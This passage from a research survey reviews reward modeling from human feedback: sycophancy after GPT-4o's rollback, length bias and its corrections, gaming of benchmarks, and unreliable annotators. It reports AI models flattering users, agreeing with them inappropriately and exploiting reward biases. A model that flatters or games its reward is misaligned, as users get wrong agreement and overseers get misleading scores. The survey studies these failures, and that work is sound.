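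With the full dataset, two rounds of DRIFT raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult real user requests, from 48.7 to 51.7. A rival method, SPIN, which treats the answers that satisfied users as the preferred ones, lowered the score to 37.9 after two rounds on a smaller sample. But SPIN trains the model to prefer ChatGPT's old answers to its own, and DRIFT does the reverse. DRIFT would therefore have an advantage if the newer Qwen model wrote better answers, so the comparison doesn't show that complaints are more informative than praise. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, DRIFT raised the win rate by 9 points, but by only 3 after an adjustment for answer length.

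Complaints can be biased too. A user who believes a false claim may object to a correct answer, and DRIFT would then mark that answer as the worse one and ask the model for something the user would like better. Neither benchmark was designed to detect this. It would be safer to treat complaints as reports of possible failures and have someone other than the user, or a program where one exists, decide whether the answer was wrong.

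### After the rollback

OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily, which would bring the reward closer to hindsight feedback, but it did not promise to stop training on votes. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block a launch over faults in behavior even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give expert testers' impressions more weight, try some updates on volunteers first and announce even minor updates.

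The older version of GPT-4o that replaced the update stayed in ChatGPT until February 13, 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that this version was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company removed it, so the rollback had not fixed the problem.

Later models vary widely in how often they agree with users inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written to elicit unwarranted agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so a very low rate is achievable, at least on this test. These were no longer the newest models when the paper appeared in October 2026, and the messages were harder than ordinary conversation. According to Губайловский's Russian news report, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки,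 но льстят всё больше*, a Stanford study of how models' known weaknesses change over time found that nearly half had disappeared, but a tendency to agree with users was one of three that had grown.

The 14-model test also supports OpenAI's suspicion about memory. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from those who seemed open to it.

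## Raters who favor longer answers, and how to correct for a known bias

Raters tend to favor longer answers. Length, unlike flattery, is easy to measure, so a developer can estimate how strongly it affects ratings and subtract that effect. But longer answers are sometimes better, and then the subtraction also removes credit for real quality.

### How much of RLHF's gain came from length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical forums, and RLCD uses pairs of answers in which a language model wrote one to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful. The researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much RLHF raised the reward within each group. They attributed the rest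 of the gain in reward to the shift toward longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

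The data favored longer answers only slightly, but the reward models magnified this bias. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward score among answers to the same prompt was 0.72. The models' predictions had low confidence for most training pairs, and the confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer.

For the bottom row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers only for coming close to a longer target length. Language models simulating human raters judged the results about as good as those from the learned reward. Any preference for length among these judges can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and won 48%. The researchers suspect that the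 KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

Another correction is to balance the data so that longer and shorter answers win equally often. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the ordinary RLHF policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

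### Newer reward models can lean the other way

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (184 and 171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often with and without padding. The oldest of the five chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer ones chose it less often when it was padded, sometimes preferring the short wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

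A simple correlation between length and score would not have revealed this overcorrection. On a broad benchmark, one of the overcorrected models still scored longer answers somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.27), possibly because the longer answers there were often better.

Training can still inflate length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. The paper's method, which rescales the reward, raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8 while barely changing the length, at 1,178 tokens. Most of the extra text was evidently unnecessary for a better score.

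In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more like a list. They then compared the choices of reward models and AI judges with the majority view of three people. The models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs because people liked the lists too. On vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. How often a model prefers a feature is therefore weak evidence of bias without a standard to compare it with.

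### Setting the length gap to zero

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier. To correct for this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{quality gap}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{L_m-L_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length effect}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

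In this formula, m is the tested model, b is the baseline, L is the length of an answer and s is the spread of the length differences. Because tanh levels off, the second 1,000 extra words matter less than the first 1,000. The last term accounts for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and recomputed the win rate. The new rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

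Suppose a model's answers win 65% of the time when they are 100 words longer than the baseline's. On the logistic scale, 65% is ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. If the extra length accounts for 0.5 of that, the remaining quality gap is 0.12, which corresponds to a win rate of 53%, so most of the model's apparent lead came from length.

The regression can estimate the length effect of 0.5 because the model writes more than the baseline on some instructions and less on others. A single win rate isn't enough to estimate it. In this example, the model would win 65% of comparisons when its answer is 100 words longer than the baseline's, 53% when the two are equally long and 41% when its answer is 100 words shorter.

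The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to game. One version of GPT-4 had scored from 22.9% to 64.3% against its own standard answers, depending on whether the prompt asked for concise or detailed answers. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's public votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena voters may also like long answers, so agreement with them is imperfect evidence that the bias is gone.

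The correction also opened a new loophole. A developer could cut every answer to a few characters, except for good answers that were already close to the baseline's length. The regression would then attribute the losses to short length and predict a high win rate at equal length. This trick raised a truncated GPT-4's score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues reduced it to 12.2% by penalizing large length effects, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before it attributes them to length.

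### Correcting the reward during training

A reward model can make the same split between quality and length. In *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the reward model has two outputs, or heads, whose sum has to predict the raters' choices. Training pushes the length head's score to correlate with length and the quality head's score not to. For a score r and a length L, with ρ as the correlation between them, the added loss is

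$$|\rho(r_{\text{quality}}, L)| - \rho(r_{\text{length}}, L)$$

Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head. In the 65% example, the length head would ideally learn the 0.5 and the quality head the 0.12.

On held-out pairs, the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy on pairs where raters had preferred the shorter answer rose from 39.3% to 45.4%. That is still worse than guessing, so removing the correlation did not make the model good at recognizing when the shorter answer was better. Eight college students compared policies that wrote answers of similar length and preferred those trained with ODIN. Because the lengths were similar, the students' own taste for long or short answers had little effect on the result.

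DPO has no separate reward model to divide into heads, so Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put the correction into the loss. They subtracted a charge of α per token from the reward and repeated DPO's derivation, which gives

$$-\log \sigma\big(g + \alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

where g is the gap between the two answers in plain DPO's loss and |y| is an answer's length. If α is 0.005 per word, a winner that is 100 words longer starts with a credit of 0.5. The first push on the model falls from 0.50 to 0.38, while a winner that is 100 words shorter gives a push of 0.62. With enough votes showing the longer answer winning 65% of the time, the policy learns a gap of 0.12, just as in the regression.

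In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, yet plain DPO produced answers about twice as long as either. A stronger KL penalty shortened them but also limited other improvements. At the same average length, the length-regularized policy had a win rate nearly 20 points higher than a policy trained with the KL penalty alone. It had also moved further from the reference policy, which means that limiting KL restricts more than length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how DPO counts the probability of the extra tokens in a longer answer, and reports outputs 10–40% shorter with better performance.

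Causal methods define an unbiased reward more strictly, as one that would stay the same if only the answer's length changed. Nobody can observe this directly in ordinary data, so *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; a different Wang from the two cited earlier) enforces a weaker condition that follows from it. The method sorts answers into length bins and penalizes differences in reward distribution between bins. At a given length, the resulting policies won more often than policies trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

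This condition can be too strict. If long answers in the data really are better on average, their rewards should be higher, but the penalty still pushes the averages together. A conditional version compares long winners only with short winners, and long losers only with short losers, so long answers can still score higher on average if they win more often. Neither version is reliably better. On film reviews with a planted link between a topic, such as music, and positive opinions, the conditional version reduced the bias more but lowered accuracy on reviews mentioning the topic from 74% to 58%, while the unconditional version raised that accuracy to 88%.

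Other researchers create the missing comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the losing answer had been rewritten with more padding, jargon or another unwanted feature. The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall, but by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose for lists and flattery, which the models had not been overvaluing. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also adds pairs that differ in real quality, so that the model learns what should count. To teach the model to ignore style, the paper matches two answers with a question that neither addresses and labels the pair a tie.

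Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They average its internal vectors separately for padded and plain answers, treat the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents padding, and remove that component before the model computes a score. This narrowed the gap between padded and plain answers on math problems, both for reward models that had favored length and for those that had penalized it. Accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

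### When the extra words are worth reading

An answer that covers four side effects of a drug has to be longer than one that covers two, so setting the length gap to zero takes away credit the better answer has earned. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that GPT-4 as a judge responds mostly to the amount of information in an answer, and only indirectly to its length. Repeating the same answer three times lowered its win rate below 50%, while asking for more detail raised it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that its method gives nearly constant reward across answer lengths on math problems. By the reasoning above, this is desirable only if the longer solutions were no better than the shorter ones.

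Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their correction assumes people want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. That assumption may suit a leaderboard, where the aim is to stop developers from gaming the score. Correcting a reward model needs more care, because the policy learns from it how much to write.

One way to correct for length bias is to compare only answers of similar length. Hu and colleagues built a version of AlpacaEval that picks a baseline answer to match the length of the tested one. DPO training still improved models' scores on this version, but by less than on the original benchmark. Matching lengths can show which of two 300-word answers is better, but not whether a 300-word answer is better than a 200-word one.

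A randomized comparison can separate the effect of padding from the effect of content. Researchers take pairs of answers, pick one answer in each pair by coin toss, and pad it without adding information. Because the choice is random, any average change in the padded answers' win rate comes from the padding. If raters prefer an answer with 100 words of padding to its plain version 57% of the time, the padding effect is 0.3 per 100 words on the logistic scale. In the earlier example, padding would then account for 0.3 of the 0.5 length effect, and content for the other 0.2. Removing only the 0.3 gives a corrected win rate of 58%, instead of the 53% from removing the full 0.5.

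Rewriting an answer to change its length can also change other features. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote each altered answer a second time to remove the added feature, then compared the two rewrites, so that any quirks of the rewriting model appear in both.

### Pressure on one bias can feed another

Even a correct estimate of the length effect doesn't guarantee a better policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with a modern reward model and a penalty for every token. Raising the penalty from zero to its highest setting shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but it also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

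Reward models already penalize expressions of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" also lengthen an answer, so a length penalty adds to the policy's incentive to omit them.

The usual tests cannot distinguish a correction that works from one that shifts the problem elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can do so, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. A correction's effect depends on the policy that developers train with the corrected reward, and the same reward model can help one policy and harm another. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

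Lamparth and colleagues also retested a correction that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. With all prompts pooled, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, however, four newer reward models favored shorter answers after the correction, and three of them were more biased than before. The within-prompt figure matters more, because training and best-of-n selection compare answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using a corrected reward to train at least two different policies, or to select their answers, and then checking correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, because biases that nobody measures can still grow.

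### Why choices alone can't reveal a bias

All these methods require someone to decide first that length is a bias, because a learner can't discover raters' biases from their choices. In the 65% example, the regression estimates that 100 extra words add 0.5 to the logistic score. That estimate would be the same whether raters valued the extra words or were misled by length.

| True value of 100 extra words | Bias toward 100 extra words | True gap between the answers | Predicted win rate |
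|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.62 | 65% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 65% |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.38 | 65% |

In the bottom row, the longer answer is worse. All three explanations predict the same choices at every length, so collecting more comparisons would not help to tell them apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann generalized this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person's behavior as the product of a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes any biases. An observer sees only the behavior. For any behavior and any reward, some planner produces that behavior from that reward, so the behavior alone can't rule out any reward.

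Scientists often settle such ties by choosing the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. Another is that they have no preferences and follow fixed habits that produce the same behavior. A third takes any sensible explanation and reverses both the reward and the planner, so that the person hates everything they seem to like and reliably chooses what they hate. This reversal barely lengthens the description. A realistic account, with ordinary human values and a list of human biases, is probably more complex than the absurd ones.

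People infer one another's wishes every day by assuming a great deal about how others think. For instance, they assume that someone who loses a chess game was probably trying to win. A learner needs similar assumptions, and they have to come from somewhere other than the behavior it observes.

### Learning with the wrong model of the rater

*Human irrationality* (2021) used simulated people with various known biases to test how much worse a learner does when it assumes that human mistakes are random. When the learner knew a person's bias, the bias sometimes made it easier to infer what the person wanted. Wrongly assuming that mistakes were random did more harm than the biases themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to notice. A learner that assumes random mistakes infers that the distant reward can't be worth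 much more.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how accurate a model of human behavior has to be to infer rewards from that behavior. In the worst case, a tiny bias in behavior can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so improving the model reliably helps. Their tests on control tasks with simulated and human data supported the theory.

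The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain how both can be true. If a model predicts that A wins 50% of the time and the true rate is 51%, the inferred reward gap is off by only 0.04. On a nearly unanimous pair, an error of the same size can make the inferred gap infinite, as can overestimating the flip rate.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the biases from data. They simulated people moving around small grid worlds with biases such as impatience and overconfidence, and trained a neural network to imitate how these simulated people planned. To get around the impossibility result, the researchers either gave the network some tasks with known rewards or started it from nearly rational planning. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planning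 algorithm with a neural network's approximation lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. The researchers concluded that learners would need to combine data with existing knowledge of human biases.

### Outside information that breaks the tie

Known answers are the clearest kind of outside information. Fein and colleagues could call a reward model's preference a mistake because they had checked the math solutions. The same test works on people. If raters who want correct solutions choose wrong ones over correct ones more often when the wrong ones are longer than when the lengths are equal, length is misleading them. For advice, outcomes can be used in the same way, as in the shopping study, where buyers found out whether a television had 8K.

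A padding experiment also needs a value judgment. If raters choose the padded version 62% of the time, the effect of padding is about 0.5 on the logistic scale. Calling all of that effect bias assumes that the padding is worthless, which votes alone can't establish. Some readers may find a slower explanation easier to follow. Researchers could ask raters whether they still prefer the longer version after learning that it contains nothing new. This would give some evidence, although the answers could be biased too.

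The correction also has to hold beyond the cases used to estimate it. A rater may be swayed by length on medical questions, where detail looks like expertise, but not on requests for a poem. Fein and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they applied their correction to open-ended prompts. They estimated a new padding direction from open-ended answers instead of reusing the one they had found on math problems.

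## Harm ratings from annotators who contradict themselves

Correcting for a rater's bias assumes that the rater has a settled opinion. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings don't reflect one. In one example, a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot returned the greeting and offered help. An annotator rated this same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

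Ghafouri and colleagues reanalyzed two public datasets. In PRISM, people talked with chatbots and scored the answers. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 user requests was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent PluriHarms annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of requests and shifted mean ratings by about 13 points, but the details in their appendix support smaller effects.

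### How often people contradicted themselves

The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same annotator had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

Many of these pairs are not contradictions. In 70 of the 136 PRISM cases, the prompt was the same but the chatbot's answers differed, so the annotator may have liked one answer better. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs differed in substance. One pair asked for a story about cruelty to a cat, once with graphic injuries and once without. In 106 of the 240 cases, the annotator rated the worse request more than 15 points higher, as Ghafouri and colleagues think they should.

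A stricter search of PRISM found 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and chatbot were the same but the scores differed by 35 points on average. The rest of the conversation could still differ, so someone who gave "You're welcome" 100 points once and 50 another time may have been scoring the help that came before it. The researchers also picked these cases for their large gaps, so the cases don't show how common such gaps are.

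The researchers judged each of the three remaining PluriHarms pairs to be the same request in different words. For these pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured inconsistency directly. Over three to five sessions, 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. On average, participants changed their answer 6–20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

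### Whom the filter removed

Ghafouri and colleagues' filter did not use repeated or reworded items. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm and privacy, and computed for each annotator and theme

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings}}$$

They then compared annotators whose average ratio was below the median with those above it.

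This ratio measures how much a person judges by topic. Suppose one annotator rates five prompts about weapons 90 each and five about privacy 30 each. The variance within each theme is zero, so the ratio is zero. A second annotator considers the details of each request and gives the five prompts in each theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. That annotator's ratio is about 1, the same as for random grouping, even if they would give the same ratings again next week. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful reader should often give different ratings within a theme.

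The "consistent" half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did, so removing the other half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

The label changes come from simulated panels of five annotators, which called a prompt harmful if most members rated it above the midpoint. Panels drawn from the consistent half disagreed with panels drawn from all annotators on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Panels drawn from the inconsistent half disagreed with the all-annotator panels on 11 prompts. The reported 18.6% matches only the sum of the two, 28 of 150. Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen mostly borderline prompts, whose labels flip easily. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many labels would change if they kept a random half of the annotators.

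The reanalysis shows that the choice of annotators can change a safety label, but not that the new labels are more accurate, because the filter also removed the more lenient raters. Ghafouri and colleagues take the link between leniency and a high ratio as evidence that unstable judgments lean toward permissiveness. But people who decide case by case may just find fewer requests harmful than people who object to a whole topic.

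Whether the filter is acceptable depends on whom the annotators represent. If they represent the developers, the developers can check the excluded ratings against their own. If they represent the public, then according to Coyne their authority comes from being a random or representative sample, and excluding the lenient half undermines that authority. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted the ratio, so the filter did not single out an obvious demographic group. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

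### Four kinds of response

Their larger argument draws on sixty years of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. He concluded that many of them had no opinion, and answers given without one became known as non-attitudes. Later research suggested that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "don't know" as an option can dramatically change the distribution of answers.

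Other people do have relevant views but form a judgment only when asked, which psychologists call a constructed preference. For example, people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing. Similarly, the annotator who rated a chatbot's neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model 87 and later 54 may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second.

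A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task or of the annotator's attention. One annotator gave an answer that only repeated the user's question 47 points on one occasion and 1 point on another. Annotators can also interpret a criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Each may be consistent, so repeating items won't reveal the problem. To find it, researchers have to interview annotators or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

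Genuine preferences stay much the same over time and across wordings, fit with the person's related attitudes and predict what the person does.

| Response | Test | Recommended handling | PRISM cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Repeat the item later and look for large swings on content that gives little reason for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | Reword the item and see whether the rating changes | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution | 14 |
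| Measurement artifact | Look for ratings that make no sense, change the order, or compare groups | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 |
| Genuine preference | Check that the rating survives repetition and rewording | Train on it and preserve real disagreement | 1 |

The last column classifies the 44 PRISM cases. All of them had failed the same repetition test, so the researchers had to classify each one by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They present this pattern as support for the four categories, but they had assigned the categories partly by type of content.

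### Whether a wavering choice is still a preference

Defenders of current practice can reply that an unstable preference can still be useful. Someone who picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model represents as a reward gap of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the choice varies because the person weighs legitimate considerations differently, but they argue that the same 75% can also come from someone with no preference, or from a feature that the model should not learn, such as wording or position. For example, a rater who always clicks the left-hand answer will choose A 75% of the time if A appears on the left that often.

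Randomizing the order of the answers would make that rater choose each one 50% of the time. Those votes would weaken the signal without favoring either answer, much as random label flips do. The effects of question wording and answer length are harder to cancel out, because developers usually ask everyone the same question and length is part of the answer itself.

Some evidence favors the reply. Bradley–Terry predicts that people will contradict themselves most often when two options are close in value, and Keswani and colleagues found that participants changed their answers most often on choices they found difficult. Average ratings can also be stable when individual raters change their answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and found a reliability of about 0.97. In *Humans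 and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), new participants rated 30 items with slightly different instructions, and their average ratings correlated at 0.97 with the original ones. Neither result rules out a bias that most raters share, since such a bias would be just as stable.

The reply works less well if the preference itself is changing. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each participant's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and apparent priorities had both shifted most than for the most stable group. In three of four tests, the error rate also rose as the training data got older. A developer could give more weight to recent choices, which makes sense if people were working out what they believed but not if they were getting tired. The developer can't tell which happened from the choices alone.

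### Telling noise from disagreement

Suppose 60% of votes favor answer A. This could mean that 60% of people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or that everyone wavers and picks A 60% of the time. In either case, two randomly chosen people would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Asking the same person twice distinguishes the two cases, because people with firm opinions would agree with themselves 100% of the time, while people who waver would do so only 52% of the time.

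In the first case, the reward model lacks information about who is rating. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, including the rater's identity, aims or momentary errors. They prove that if every pair of answers is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their average win rate against the others, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count.

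The result can differ from a ranking by average utility, which is how much each answer benefits people on average. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users are experienced programmers and 40% are beginners. Both groups ask for help with a bug and value three possible answers as follows.

| Answer | Experienced users | Beginners | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
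| Code with an explanation | 8 | 10 | 8.8 | 70% |
| Link to a tutorial | 2 | 6 | 3.6 | 20% |

If the dataset compares only the first two answers, code alone wins 60% of the votes and gets the higher reward, although the explained version is better on average. Adding the tutorial reverses this order, even though nobody's opinion of the first two answers has changed. Everyone prefers the explained code to the tutorial, so the explained code's average win rate rises to (40% + 100%)/2 = 70%, while code alone stays at 60% because it wins 60% of the votes in each of its comparisons.

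More votes would not reveal the average utilities. If there were only the first two answers, beginners who valued code alone at 9 instead of 0 would vote exactly as before, but code alone would now have the higher average, 9.6 to 8.8. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. The ranking from votes does match it if the hidden variation follows the same well-behaved distribution for every answer and is independent between answers, as ordinary random error might be. Average utility is also not always the better goal, because a few people with extreme preferences can outweigh everyone else.

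### Predicting a range of scores

Instead of one score, Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward models predict a distribution of scores for each answer. One version gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and computes the chance that a rater prefers A to B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio into a probability. If raters split over an answer, the model can give it a large σ. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores, so it can also represent two opposing camps.

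A developer can then rank answers by a low point in the distribution instead of the mean. This is cautious in the same way as pessimistic scoring of ensembles, except that the spread comes from the raters' judgments rather than differences between reward models.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained the reward models without labels showing which instruction applied. In the version that predicted a mean and standard deviation for each answer's score, differences between the answers' means explained 89% of the variation in predicted scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were pooled. The lower figure for the pooled data therefore revealed the conflict between the two aims.

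The experiment also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time. The version with a fixed set of scores ranked the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time when it used the mean of each answer's distribution, but 13.4% when it used the lowest 1%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with either ranking, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The experiment did not train a chatbot on these rewards, so it doesn't show how much safer one would become.

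A wide distribution still doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or each person wavers, because both count as hidden context. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 chatbot answers, which helps to measure the spread, but separating the two sources also requires asking some people to rate the same item again. Li and colleagues' data suggest that some of the disagreement is systematic. Annotators with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while those with more education gave lower ones. On their own, such traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings.

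### Asking better questions

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. At 5%, this adds about $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. They suggest at least 15–20 repeats per person. With 20 repeats, the estimate for someone who is truly consistent 80% of the time has a standard error of 9 points, which is precise enough to catch someone answering at random but not to rank ordinary annotators reliably.

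*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore trained and tested their reward model only on the clear preferences. With so few comparisons, the difference between 74% and 59% could be due to chance. Discarding slight preferences also removes the close comparisons, where a reward model most needs training data.

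Repeating a pair in the opposite order also tests for position effects. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and no rating changed by more than one point when they saw the pair again in reverse order. AI judges can be much more sensitive to order. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) reports that 16.5–36.3% of its AI judgments depended on which answer came first, and it excludes those judgments from its win rates. Random ordering requires no repeat ratings and prevents a consistent advantage for either answer, but it leaves the noise from position effects in the data.

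A "no preference" option keeps some of that noise out. In the memory study, people chose "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgments, or 18%. If they had been forced to choose and had done so at random, those labels would have carried no information. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a separate "cannot judge" option, since a rater who doesn't understand two answers may have no opinion, unlike one who finds them equally good. None of these studies tests whether either option leads to a better-trained model.

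Clearer criteria should help when annotators interpret a question differently, but a narrower criterion doesn't always increase agreement. The similarity study measured agreement between raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.37 for overall similarity. It was slightly lower, at 0.33, for similarity of meaning, even though that question was more specific than the one about overall similarity.

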